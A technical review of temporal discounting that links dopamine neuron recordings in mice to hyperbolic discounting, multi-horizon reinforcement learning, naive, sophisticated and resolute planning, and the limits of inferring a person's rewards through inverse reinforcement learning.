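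Exponential curves also fitted the individual neurons significantly better than hyperbolas. An earlier study had concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically, but Masset and colleagues suggest that this was an error caused by using unexpected rewards to measure the response at zero delay. Any surprising event can make a dopamine neuron fire, which would exaggerate the drop between no delay and a short one. Their own task avoided that comparison, and a signal 1.25 seconds before the odour reduced the surprise. However, they tested each neuron at only four delays, so the conclusion depends more on the whole set of neurons than on the fit for any one of them.

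The second task provided an independent measurement. Thirteen mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed and received water 7.35 seconds after it started moving. The mice could run, but running did not change what they saw. Of 90 dopamine neurons, 53 became significantly more active as the reward approached, 32 became significantly less active and five showed no clear trend.

Differences in discounting can explain why some neurons ramped up and others down. Suppose that the value of a place in the corridor grows at a proportional rate g as the reward approaches, and that a neuron's discount rate is r. Before the water arrives, its prediction error is

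error = (g - r)V

The same comparison of growth and discounting determines whether a growing reward is worth waiting for. If g is 0.58 per second, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.77 has a discount rate of 0.26, which is below g, so its error is positive and grows with V. A neuron with a factor of 0.35 has a rate of 1.05, which is above g, so its error becomes increasingly negative. When value doesn't grow at a constant proportional rate, the activity of neurons with intermediate factors can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as it did in some of them.

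The discount factors fitted to this task had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day, and the two sets of discount factors had a rank correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0013). If the spread in each task had been pure measurement error, the two sets should not have been correlated. Masset and colleagues conclude that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among the others, is a property of the cell.

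The correlation is moderate, so much of the difference between neurons in one task did not carry over to the other. Some of what carried over could reflect differences between mice. If one mouse was thirstier or more attentive than another in both tasks, all its neurons might have appeared to have higher discount factors in both. Pooling neurons from several mice would then produce a correlation even if the differences between cells within each mouse were not stable. Masset and colleagues found a range of discount factors within each of the two mice with enough neurons to analyse separately, but testing the correlation within single mice would require more neurons from each.

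The second measurement also depends on a model, in which each neuron had its own gain, baseline and discount factor, and the value function could take a flexible shape. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ramps depend on timescales in the environment, which is a reason to expect the fitted discount factors to change with the setting. Such changes could alter every neuron's horizon without changing the neurons' ranking.

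### A single value or several

The neurons recorded in the corridor experiment might all help the mouse learn a single value for each place, or each neuron might learn its own values. Masset and colleagues fitted both kinds of model and got similar results, but the difference is crucial to explaining the origin of hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose that the mouse averages the neurons' prediction errors and uses the result to update a single value. If γ₁, γ₂, … have the average γ̄, then

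average error = r + γ̄V(next) - V(now)

This is the ordinary formula with one discount factor. If each step lasts a second, the mouse learns the same values from neurons with factors of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.77 as from three neurons with a factor of 0.56. It then discounts exponentially and gives water after 9.375 seconds a weight of 0.004. To obtain the weight of 0.03 in the table, the mouse must keep the three valuations separate while it learns and add them up afterwards. Different discount factors therefore produce a mixture in valuation only if the brain keeps the values at least partly separate.

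Masset and colleagues treat the two models as extremes, with partial mixing in between. If the brain mixes the values heavily, the animal itself would discount almost exponentially, even with a wide spread of discount factors.

### A code for when a reward will come

The spread of discount factors might serve a different purpose. A single neuron's response cannot distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, but two neurons with different factors can. For a reward of size R after t seconds, neurons with factors of 0.77 and 0.35 respond in proportion to R · 0.77^t and R · 0.35^t. The ratio of their responses is

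(0.77/0.35)^t = 2.2^t

which does not depend on R. If one response is 3.26 times the other, the reward is 1.5 seconds away, whatever its size. With more neurons and more discount factors, the same principle can recover several rewards at different times.

Masset and colleagues applied a mathematical version of this to their recordings. They estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials and used the responses in the other half to reconstruct when the mouse expected water. The reconstruction came close to the true delays, and it failed when they shuffled the neurons' identities. For the three longer delays, it was more accurate than a reconstruction from a model with a single discount factor, but not for the shortest.

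*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), published alongside it in *Nature*, extends the idea to the size of rewards. Standard temporal-difference learning keeps only the average discounted reward and loses information about how amounts and delays vary. In mice, Sousa and colleagues found dopamine neurons that differed both in how they discounted delay and in how they responded to reward size. The researchers could reconstruct a map of the probable sizes and times of future rewards from less than half a second of activity after a cue. The predicted times also correlated with the animals' anticipatory behaviour.

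Such a map can support almost any discount function. Once an animal knows what will arrive and when, it can give each date whatever weight suits the situation. The weights on individual neurons can even be negative. If a neuron with a discount factor of 0.77 has a weight of 1.3 and one with a factor of 0.35 has a weight of -0.3, a reward keeps 95% of its value after 0.6 seconds, 82% after 1.5 and 48% after 3.75. Impatience increases with delay, as the momentary discount rate rises from about 0.02 per second at first to 0.26 later. Positive weights on the same two neurons cannot produce this pattern. The recordings therefore restrict the animal's choices only when combined with a claim about how the rest of the brain uses the signals.

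### Dopamine in different parts of the striatum

The timescale of dopamine signals also seems to vary between the brain areas that receive them. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. Spontaneous fluctuations were slowest in the ventral part, faster in the dorsomedial part and fastest in the dorsolateral part. In the same order, the signals depended on a shorter history of rewards and discounted future rewards more steeply.

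These three measures agree, so the gradient is less likely to result from one way of fitting a discount factor. But a signal that fluctuates faster in general may appear to discount more steeply for reasons unrelated to the value of waiting. Masset and colleagues recorded neurons within one part of the midbrain and found no significant relationship between a neuron's discount factor and how far to the side it lay, though they took few recordings far to the side.

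In Tanaka's scans of people, the ventral striatum matched predictions with the shortest horizons, whereas in rats it had the longest. Both results could be correct, because the scans measured blood oxygen, which is not a direct measure of dopamine, and the tasks and species also differed. But researchers have not agreed on which brain regions correspond to the short-sighted and far-sighted components of a person's choices.

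### From neurons to human choices

The discount factors that Masset and colleagues measured cannot by themselves explain why someone prefers 10 euros today to 12 tomorrow. At a factor of 0.77 per second, a reward a minute away has less than a millionth of its immediate value, and tomorrow's payment has effectively none. A horizon of 30 days would require a factor of about 0.9999996 per second. If neurons with such factors exist, the odour task could not have identified them, because even a neuron with a horizon of 100 seconds would keep 91% of its response at the longest delay.

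The brain may be able to stretch the same range of factors over longer periods, but the two tasks provide no evidence of this. The wait in the corridor was longer than three of the four delays in the odour task, yet the average factor in the corridor was lower. A mouse also learns a delay of a few seconds by experiencing it repeatedly, whereas a person is usually just told about a payment due next year. Recordings from mice therefore don't show how a human brain represents a delay it has never experienced.

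Serotonin neurons may also carry slower signals. In *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, researchers gave mice rewards in some blocks of trials and punishments in others. Serotonin neurons fired differently before trials in reward blocks than in punishment blocks, apparently reflecting the recent run of good or bad outcomes. None of 28 neurons in the area that contains the dopamine cells showed this difference, including 15 confirmed dopamine neurons. The spread among dopamine neurons may therefore not fully explain an animal's time horizons.

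The link to behaviour is weak even within Masset and colleagues' experiments. The mice never had to choose between rewards, so the researchers used anticipatory licking as a proxy for discounting. They found no correlation between licking and the neurons' discount factors in either task. This does not contradict Sousa and colleagues' result, since a population of neurons can carry accurate information about timing even if no single neuron's discount factor predicts what the animal does. But the experiments did not test the step that a mixture needs, in which an animal compares two rewards by adding up the neurons' valuations.

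Masset and colleagues argue that hyperbolic discounting can arise from a weighted sum of exponential discount functions, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed. They leave open how the brain would recruit different neurons in different situations. In their simulations, the values computed at different discount rates were inputs to a decision network and did not determine behaviour directly. If the brain recruits mostly neurons that discount steeply in one task and mostly neurons that discount slowly in another, the weights are not fixed. This would fit the results of the mosaic task that Schweighofer and colleagues gave to a group of men, where most of each man's weight was on a narrow range of discount rates that suited the task. But if a model allows new weights for every task, researchers can no longer use it to predict the shape of a person's discounting in one task from her choices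 in another.

Researchers could test the missing step by suppressing a mouse's more far-sighted dopamine neurons while it chooses between a little water soon and more water later. Suppose its choices depend on an equal mixture of the three discount factors in the table, and suppression removes the factor of 0.77 and leaves the other two with equal weights. The value of water after 0.6 seconds should then fall by about a tenth and that of water after 9.375 seconds by more than nine tenths, so the mouse should become far less willing to accept long waits. If the mouse uses these neurons mainly to tell when water will arrive, suppression should instead make its timing less accurate, with some errors too early and others too late.

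## How an agent with several horizons learns and acts

Before an animal or a machine can add up valuations at several discount factors, it has to learn them from experience. With one discount factor γ, it can do this a step at a time. If an agent is going to receive the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its situation has the value

V(now) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …) = r₀ + γV(next)

This is the Bellman equation, in which a single number, V(next), contains everything the agent needs to know about the future. The agent can therefore correct its estimate of V(now) after one step, without waiting to see how things turn out. Temporal-difference learning, the method that describes the firing of dopamine neurons, depends on this one-step correction.

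Under the hyperbola 1/(1 + t), V(next) is not enough to calculate the current value. Suppose one reward of 10 arrives at the next step and another of 20 arrives one step later. At the next step both will be worth 10, but now the reward of 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 and the reward of 20 is worth 20/3 = 6.67. No formula that uses only V(next) can give both values. The recursive rule that Zarr and colleagues tested avoids this problem by also using the size of the reward, but it reproduces the hyperbola exactly only for a single reward.

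Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated an agent that applied hyperbolic discounting at each step. If the agent treats a ten-step delay as a single wait, a reward keeps 1/11 of its value. If it passes through ten separate situations instead, it halves the value ten times, leaving 1/1024. Its discounting therefore depends on how it divides up time.

### One value for each discount factor

They solved this by dividing the agent into "micro-agents". Each has a discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1, its own table of values and its own prediction errors, so each can use the Bellman equation. In the example, a micro-agent with factor γ values the two rewards at 10γ and 20γ². Averaged over all factors, these values are 5 and 6.67. They match the hyperbola however many situations the agent passes through.

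The micro-agents' tables have to stay separate. When they shared one table, the agent went back to discounting exponentially across a chain of situations, because every step multiplied the shared value by the average factor of 0.5. The same thing would happen in a mouse that averaged its neurons' prediction errors.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave the model a version of Mazur's test for pigeons. The simulated agent chose between two levers, one of which gave a larger reward after a longer delay. The researchers looked for the delay at which it pressed both levers equally often in 300 trials. The extra wait it accepted for the larger reward grew with the delay to the smaller one, as it did in the pigeons. The model became more patient when they gave it more micro-agents with high discount factors.

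One proposed test of the model is to join several delays together, because separate tables predict that dividing a delay makes no difference. Read's experiments on subadditive discounting come close to this test, and people discounted more when they considered a delay in parts. The effect was far smaller than the drop from 1/11 to 1/1024, but separate tables alone do not explain it.

### Many horizons in a game-playing program

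Fedus and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the values. Their network has shared layers and a small separate output for each discount factor. Each output estimates a Q-value, the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action. The agent then adds the Q-values, weighted so that the combined discounting approximates a hyperbola. For k = 0.05 per step, half the weight belongs to factors above 0.966. Learning can become unstable when a factor is very close to 1, so Fedus and colleagues capped the largest factor, which makes the agent discount very distant rewards more steeply than the hyperbola does.

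They first tested the method in a simple world in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent may die on the way, and each attempt has a different, hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. By Sozou's argument, path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²), so paths 4 and 5 are the best, at 2.22 each. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 also chooses path 4, but it values path 10 at 0.80 instead of 1.67. Given only paths 1 and 10, it would take path 1, which is worth only 0.95.

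The weighted sum of Q-values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while single discount factors had errors between 0.57 and 2.81. Much of this advantage came from knowing the distribution of hazards. Halving k from its correct value raised the error of the hyperbolic values to 0.81, above the best single factor's 0.57. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic values had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a single factor of 0.975.

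Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, at the time a leading program for learning Atari video games. The hyperbolic version did better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they built another version that learned values at all the discount factors but chose its actions with only one. It did nearly as well, with no significant difference between the two versions. The gain therefore seems to have come from learning values at many horizons rather than from choosing actions with hyperbolic discounting. Predicting rewards at several timescales may have helped the shared layers learn more useful features of the games.

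Learning many horizons did not always help. It improved a simpler program, C51, in nine of ten games, but in four of ten it worked badly with Rainbow's method of replaying surprising experiences more often. The comparison still suggests another interpretation of the dopamine recordings, that an animal could benefit from neurons with many discount factors while it learns, even if its choices depended on only one.

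### Adding and voting

In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, each micro-agent contributes its expected value for every action, and the model adds these values and chooses in proportion to the totals. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe this as voting, but a real vote could lead to different choices.

The gym example from Skalse and Abate shows the difference. Buying a membership is worth -1, exercising is worth -16 and the later benefit is worth 30. Averaging over discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbolic discounting that leads the woman to buy the membership and then skip the exercise. For a single factor γ, the plan is worth -1 - 16γ + 30γ² at the start, and exercising is worth -16 + 30γ when it is time to exercise.

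| Discount factor | Buying and exercising, valued at the start | Exercising, valued at the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -2.3 | -13 |
| 0.3 | -3.1 | -7 |
| 0.5 | -1.5 | -1 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Average of all factors from 0 to 1 | 1 | -1 |

At the start, the plan is worth choosing only at discount factors above 0.59, about 41% of them. She would reject it by majority vote but accept it by adding the values, which reach 13 at the highest factors and never fall below about -3.1 at the low ones. At the door, exercising is the better choice at 47% of the factors, and both adding and voting lead her to go home.

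In any choice between two dated payments, including this one, only the factors above some level favour waiting, so the majority always agrees with the median factor, here 0.5. An agent that settled such choices by majority vote would act like an exponential discounter with that factor and would show no decreasing impatience. To choose hyperbolically, the agent must therefore add the values, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. More complicated plans can divide the factors in other ways, and majority votes can then form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as Jackson and Yariv showed for groups.

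### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Adding still leaves open what the woman should do at the start, since the total favours exercising before she buys the membership and opposes it afterwards. Skalse and Abate define three ways of planning:

- A naive planner makes the best plan from where she stands, takes its first step, and then plans again. She ignores the fact that she may not follow the rest of the plan.
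- A sophisticated planner takes the best action now, given what she will actually do later.
- A resolute planner makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

| Planner | At the start | At the door | Value of the outcome, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | buys | goes home | -1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | – | 0 |
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 1 |

If the gym charges members 2 for a missed session, going home is worth -2 at the door and exercising is still worth -1, so any member exercises. The sophisticated planner therefore buys this membership, although she would refuse one without the penalty. The naive planner sees no advantage in the penalty because she already expects to exercise. In the experiment on tedious work, the participants who accepted a free commitment seem to have had some of this sophistication.

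Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of planner behave identically under exponential discounting, and that all three kinds of plan exist for any discount function if the task must end within a fixed number of steps. However, sophisticated planning can lead to more than one result. If the benefit of exercising is 32 instead of 30, exercising and going home are worth the same at the door. A woman who expects to exercise values the plan at 1.67 and buys the membership, while one who expects to go home does not buy it. Both are sophisticated. Someone who tossed a coin at each stage would not be sophisticated, because even a half chance of exercising makes the membership worth buying (0.33), so she should buy it rather than leave the purchase to chance.

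An agent that learns a value for each discount factor can become either naive or sophisticated, depending on which later actions it assumes when estimating those values. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent assumes that it will take the best action afterwards. If the woman assumed the best action for each factor separately, her estimates at high factors would be based on exercising and those at low factors on going home. The average value of buying would then be 1.76, which is higher than the value of any plan she could actually follow. She would buy the membership and then go home, and repeating the mistake would not correct her estimates.

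The proof by Fedus and colleagues that Q-values can be added avoids this problem because it requires all the Q-values to refer to the same behaviour. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents meet this requirement because they learn from what the whole agent actually does. An agent that learned about the gym in this way would discover that it goes home when it reaches the door, which makes buying a membership worth -1 at every discount factor. It would stop buying memberships, and so would learn from experience alone to behave like a sophisticated planner.

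### How the weights change in a resolute planner

A resolute planner at step t still uses the weights that she gave to each date at the start. A reward s steps after t therefore has the weight

D(t + s) = Σ w_i γ_i^(t+s) = Σ (w_i γ_i^t) γ_i^s

If she keeps to her plan, then after t steps she acts as if the weight on each factor had changed from w_i to w_i γ_i^t. Low factors lose weight fastest, so high factors increasingly determine her choices. At the gym door, one step into the plan, a factor of 0.9 has nine times the weight of a factor of 0.1, although they began with equal weights. The weighted average factor has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so exercising is now worth -16 + 30 · 2/3 = 4. After ten steps, the average would be 11/12.

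These are also the weights that a Bayesian gives to possible hazard rates after a promised reward has survived to step t. On day ten, a resolute planner with daily factors of 0.5 and 0.95 would therefore wait for the next day's 12 euros, as the Bayesian does. Unlike the Bayesian, she has learned nothing about the promise and only needs to remember when she made her plan.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) apply the changing weights to Atari games in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. They object that the program by Fedus and colleagues returns to its original weights at every step, so its behaviour need not be the best plan for any fixed goal. They compared a resolute program with one that reset its weights this way, using the same hyperbolic discount function for both. The resolute program did better in 39 of 50 games, with an average improvement of 40% and a median of 18%. It still did considerably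 better when the other program also knew how much time had passed.

The tests used three training runs per game and a fifth of the usual amount of training, and Moghimi and colleagues do not claim that their program is among the best. The resolute program also becomes more far-sighted as a game goes on. Late points count as much toward the score as early ones, so some of the improvement may come from being more far-sighted rather than from keeping to a plan.

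Resolute planning may be better for playing games without being a better model of people. Moghimi and colleagues argue that a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, cannot capture preference reversals. They have in mind decreasing impatience, which a resolute planner does show. But a strict preference reversal means abandoning a plan merely because a reward has come close, and a resolute planner never does this. Many of the participants who put off tedious work seem to have done so, and a naive planner who goes back to her original weights reproduces this behaviour.

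With a true hyperbola, the planner's patience keeps rising. The proportion of value that she keeps over the next step grows from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 after nine steps and approaches 1, so the usual proof that step-by-step learning succeeds in an endless task fails. With a finite number of discount factors, the proportion approaches the largest of them, which avoids the problem as long as that factor is below 1.

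### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that must work or play each day. A day's play is worth 0.5 and a day's work 0.3. The agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 a day and work by 0.9. Unlike a mixture in valuation, where every factor applies to every reward, each kind of reward here has its own factor. The agent adds the two values:

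| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. A naive agent makes the same plan every day, so it plays for ever and gets the worst result in the table.

No stationary policy can reach 3.20, since the agent faces the same situation every day. Choosing at random does not help, because an agent that plays with probability p each day gets 3 - 2p, which is at most 3.00. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, 1994) proves a general result for agents that maximise a sum of rewards with different discount factors. Even with finitely many situations and actions, every stationary policy may fall short of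 the best result by more than some fixed amount. Policies that also depend on the date can do as well as any others.

*Mixed Criteria*, a later review by Feinberg and Shwartz, explains how to turn such a problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor by treating the date as part of the agent's situation. In Pitis's example, one can discount all rewards by 0.9 a day and multiply the reward for play by a further 0.5/0.9 each day. Before the common discount, play is then worth 0.5 today, 0.28 tomorrow and 0.15 the day after, while work stays at 0.3. Ordinary methods can now find the plan of playing once and then working.

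After the first day, this agent no longer needs to know the date, because work is always better. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a similar result for problems with constraints, such as a limit on some cost. If any policy can satisfy the constraints, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step.

A best plan may not exist if the far-sighted part of the agent values only its average reward over an endless future. Krass, Filar and Sinha studied such combinations of discounted and average reward in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*. Suppose the agent in Pitis's example valued only its long-run average reward from work. One more day of play before starting work would then always improve the plan, because no finite delay changes a long-run average. Playing for n days and then working would bring the total closer to 1.3 as n increased,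 but playing for ever would yield only 1.

### Why consistent agents need a memory

Pitis shows that the difficulty does not come from carelessly choosing how to combine the objectives. The proof starts from three main requirements. First, the agent's preferences, and those of each objective, must satisfy the standard axioms of choice under uncertainty. Second, if every objective is indifferent between two plans, the agent must be indifferent too. Third, the agent must be dynamically consistent, meaning that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow.

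John Harsanyi's theorem implies that an agent satisfying the axioms and the condition about indifference must add the objectives' values with fixed weights. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the agent's preference between them depends on work alone, so delaying both by a day must multiply the difference in their value by 0.9. If the plans are equally good for work but differ in play, the factor must be 0.5. A consistent agent whose rewards depend only on its current situation and action has the same factor for both comparisons, so it cannot meet all the requirements.

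The solution is to let rewards depend on the past. In Pitis's method, the agent needs only one additional number for each objective, to track that objective's current weight. The agent then works on the second day because it remembers that it has already had its day of play. In the gym example, the woman would need to remember at the door that she began her plan one step earlier.

Remembering restores consistency, but when the objectives belong to different people, as in Pitis's example of a household robot that serves a married couple, it gives the more patient person more influence every day. Pitis therefore also considers compromises, including a commitment that lasts for a limited number of steps and a form of discounting that gives up some consistency to treat generations more fairly.

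### Equilibria between successive selves

Foresight alone does not help the agent that must choose between work and play, because today's choice has no effect on what it can do tomorrow. If it expects its future behaviour to be the same whatever it does now, playing is worth 0.5 and working only 0.3, so a sophisticated agent also plays for ever.

The agent can do better if its later behaviour depends on what it does today. Suppose its rule is to work every day until it first plays, and then to play for ever. Working today and continuing to work is worth 3.00, while playing today and for ever after is worth 1.00, so it works. Once it has played, it has no reason to start working again, so the threat of playing for ever is credible. Economists treat such an agent as a series of selves in a game against each other, an idea that goes back to Strotz. The rule is an equilibrium if no self gains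 by departing from it, given how later selves will respond.

Mathematicians have worked out such equilibria for agents with several discount rates. Jia, Liang and Luo (2026), in *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount*, reject resolute planning as a model because they think people will abandon a plan once it looks worse than the alternatives. They study a company whose discount function is a mixture of exponentials, and which chooses how much effort to make and when to pay dividends until it runs out of money. Because time is continuous, a single self would act only for an instant and could change nothing, so they ask whether the company could gain by departing from its rule for a short period.

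They found equilibria with simple thresholds. When paying dividends costs relatively little, the company makes the greatest possible effort if its surplus is below one threshold and pays dividends if it is above another. When dividends cost more, it pays them above a threshold but makes no effort, even when it is close to ruin. The company needs to know only its current surplus to follow either rule, whereas a resolute planner might also need to know how long ago it made its plan.

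Learning an equilibrium by trial and error is harder than calculating one for a known problem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on this in continuous time as very limited. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) reaches an equilibrium by repeatedly improving a policy, for agents that also receive a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. Which equilibrium an agent reaches can make a large difference. In the choice between work and play, an agent without a memory can learn only to play for ever, for a total of 1.00, while one that remembers its lapses could also learn to work every day, for a total of 3.00.

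## Inferring values when the horizons are unknown

Planning derives behaviour from rewards and discount factors. Inferring what a person values means working backwards, from a record of what she did to the rewards that would explain it. Economists have done this since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists since 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they now use much the same mathematics for different purposes.

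Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been very high for so long that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Computer scientists mostly want to train machines from human examples. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the recommended routes. In both cases, the inferred rewards must remain valid in situations the data do not cover.

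The two fields also share a model of the person. She is in some state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. An action's total value to her is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

with a single discount factor γ. Someone who always maximised Q would do the same thing every time she was in the same state, but real people vary. Economists attribute the variation to influences that the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood. Many IRL researchers instead assume that the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions the two explanations lead to the same formula:

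ln(P(a)/P(b)) = Q(s, a) - Q(s, b)

Here P(a) is the probability that she takes action a, and values are measured in units of the noise in her choices. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is all that observers can learn from her behaviour in a state, however long they watch. They must infer the rewards, the discounting and any planning mistakes from these log-odds.

### One factor and a change of preference

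The woman who takes 10 euros today over 12 tomorrow chooses the 12 when both dates are ten days later. No single discount factor fits both choices, so observers who assume a single factor must either treat one choice as a mistake or suppose that immediate money brings her some extra reward.

If the observers allow for slips in her choices, a very low single factor fits best. At a factor of 0.5, with little noise, she would almost certainly take the 10 today. The later payments would be worth so little to her that she would choose between them almost at random. Under this model, the probability that she gives both answers can approach one half but cannot exceed it. If she gave the same two answers ten times, the best single factor would give her record a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. A mixture of the factors 0.5 and 0.95 could make the same record almost certain. With the single factor,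 the observers would also conclude that she looks two days ahead and hardly cares about next month, although she consistently prefers to wait when the dates are further away.

A second discount factor improves the fit only for people who reverse their preferences. A little over half the people in the experiments that Halevy and others analysed gave matching answers about near and distant payments, and a second factor would not help explain those answers.

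An extra reward for immediacy can fit both answers perfectly. Suppose γ is 0.95 and getting money at the moment of choosing gives her extra pleasure worth 2 euros. The 10 euros today are then worth 12 to her and tomorrow's 12 euros are worth 11.40, so she takes the 10. When both payments come later, neither brings the extra pleasure, so she prefers the 12.

The observers now explain her impatience as something she values, which changes what they should expect her to want. Suppose she can choose between the two later payments today or leave the decision until day ten. If she waits, she will take the 10 euros and enjoy the extra pleasure, which together are worth 7.18 to her today. Binding herself to the 12 euros is worth only 6.83, so she should leave the decision open. A second woman, a sophisticated beta-delta discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, gives the same answers about the dated payments,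 but she values binding herself at 8.60 and leaving the choice open at 7.24, so she should be willing to pay for the commitment. An assistant that assumed the wrong explanation would either commit the first woman to the 12 euros when she would rather wait or leave the second with a choice she wants to avoid.

### Building present bias into the inference

Observers can instead assume from the start that the person may discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate cite three papers that do this: Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), Chan, Critch and Dragan (2019), and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022). They note that none of these papers formally establishes how much of the reward function its method can recover. Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of their naive, sophisticated and resolute planners, in which actions with higher values are more likely but never certain.

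Their gym example shows how the inference would work. Suppose that the observers know the rewards (-1 for buying a membership, -16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit) and see a woman buy a membership and then go home. Each kind of planner gives this a different probability:

| Planner | Buys | Goes home after buying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 73% | 73% | 53% |
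| Sophisticated, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 27% | 73% | 20% |
| Exponential, with the factor that fits best | 27% | almost 100% | 27% |

The evidence favours the naive planner over the best exponential planner by about two to one, and a few more wasted memberships would make the evidence strong.

But the observers set out to discover the rewards. If they do not know them, they can assume that she enjoys buying memberships, with a reward of 1 instead of -1. An exponential planner with that reward and a discount factor of 0.5 buys 73% of the time and goes home 73% of the time, exactly like the naive planner in the first row. The observers could not tell the two apart from any number of visits to this gym, even though the naive planner wants to exercise and fails, while the exponential planner just likes being a member.

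A different offer could distinguish the hyperbolic woman from the exponential one. Suppose the gym offers a free session tomorrow that she must accept or refuse today, and she can't back out later. The hyperbolic woman values it at -16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so she accepts 88% of the time. The exponential woman values it at -16 · 0.5 + 30 · 0.25 = -0.5, so she accepts 38% of the time.

All these models assume that the woman already knows how unpleasant exercise is. If she doesn't, she may waste a membership simply because she is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study observers who watch someone learn. They prove that if the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, observers can come to act almost as well as the best policy, but cannot in general work out how much better one action is than another. Their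 analysis leaves out discounting. In the gym example, a learner should eventually stop buying memberships she doesn't use, while a naive planner would keep buying them, so a long record would help to tell the two apart.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even observers who know exactly how a person discounts cannot recover her rewards completely. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this in 2002 for exponential discounting. As Kang explains their result, one can choose any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the rewards with

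r(s, a) + Φ(s) - γ · (expected Φ of the next state)

without changing behaviour at all. The change makes every action in a state better or worse by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It also adjusts the rewards of the actions that lead to that state, so that reaching it is neither more nor less attractive than before. Kang adds that this is the only ambiguity if the discount factor is known.

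Skalse and Abate extend the result to any discount function, for tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. Their Theorems 6 and 7 show that, for noisy sophisticated and noisy naive planners, unlimited data determine the rewards except for changes that shift the values of all the actions in a state equally. These changes depend on the environment, and because no simple formula gives them, one has to calculate them backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate have no equivalent theorem for resolute planners, whose behaviour in a state can depend on when they reach it.

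The ambiguity becomes serious when someone wants to use the inferred rewards with a different discount function. Suppose an assistant knows that the woman at the gym discounts by 1/(1 + t) and has watched her for years. Both of these sets of rewards fit everything she does:

| Action | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | -1 | 14 |
| Exercising | -16 | -46 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | -30 |
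| Enjoying the benefit | 30 | 30 |

In the second set, the rewards for both actions at the gym are lower by 30, and the reward for buying a membership is higher by 15. The 15 offsets the 30 because the hyperbolic discount function halves a reward one step away. The differences in value that determine her choices are the same in both columns, whether she is naive or sophisticated.

Now suppose the assistant wants to advise her as if she were far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.95. Under the first set of rewards, joining the gym and exercising is worth 10.9, so the assistant should encourage her to join. Under the second, joining is worth -2.6 at best, so she should stay at home. The compensation of 15 was correct for a discount factor of 0.5 but is too small when she gives the next day almost full weight. The assistant can't tell from her behaviour which advice is right.

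Theorem 9 generalises this example to almost any environment in which a person's choices affect where she ends up, and to any two discount functions that reduce a reward by different proportions over the first step. For any set of rewards, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. For the woman at the gym, the theorem applies to every exponential factor except 0.5, which is the proportion of a reward's value she keeps over the first day. Theorem 8 shows that discount functions that agree over the first step but differ later lead to the same problem in at least one environment, though it doesn't guarantee this for most environments.

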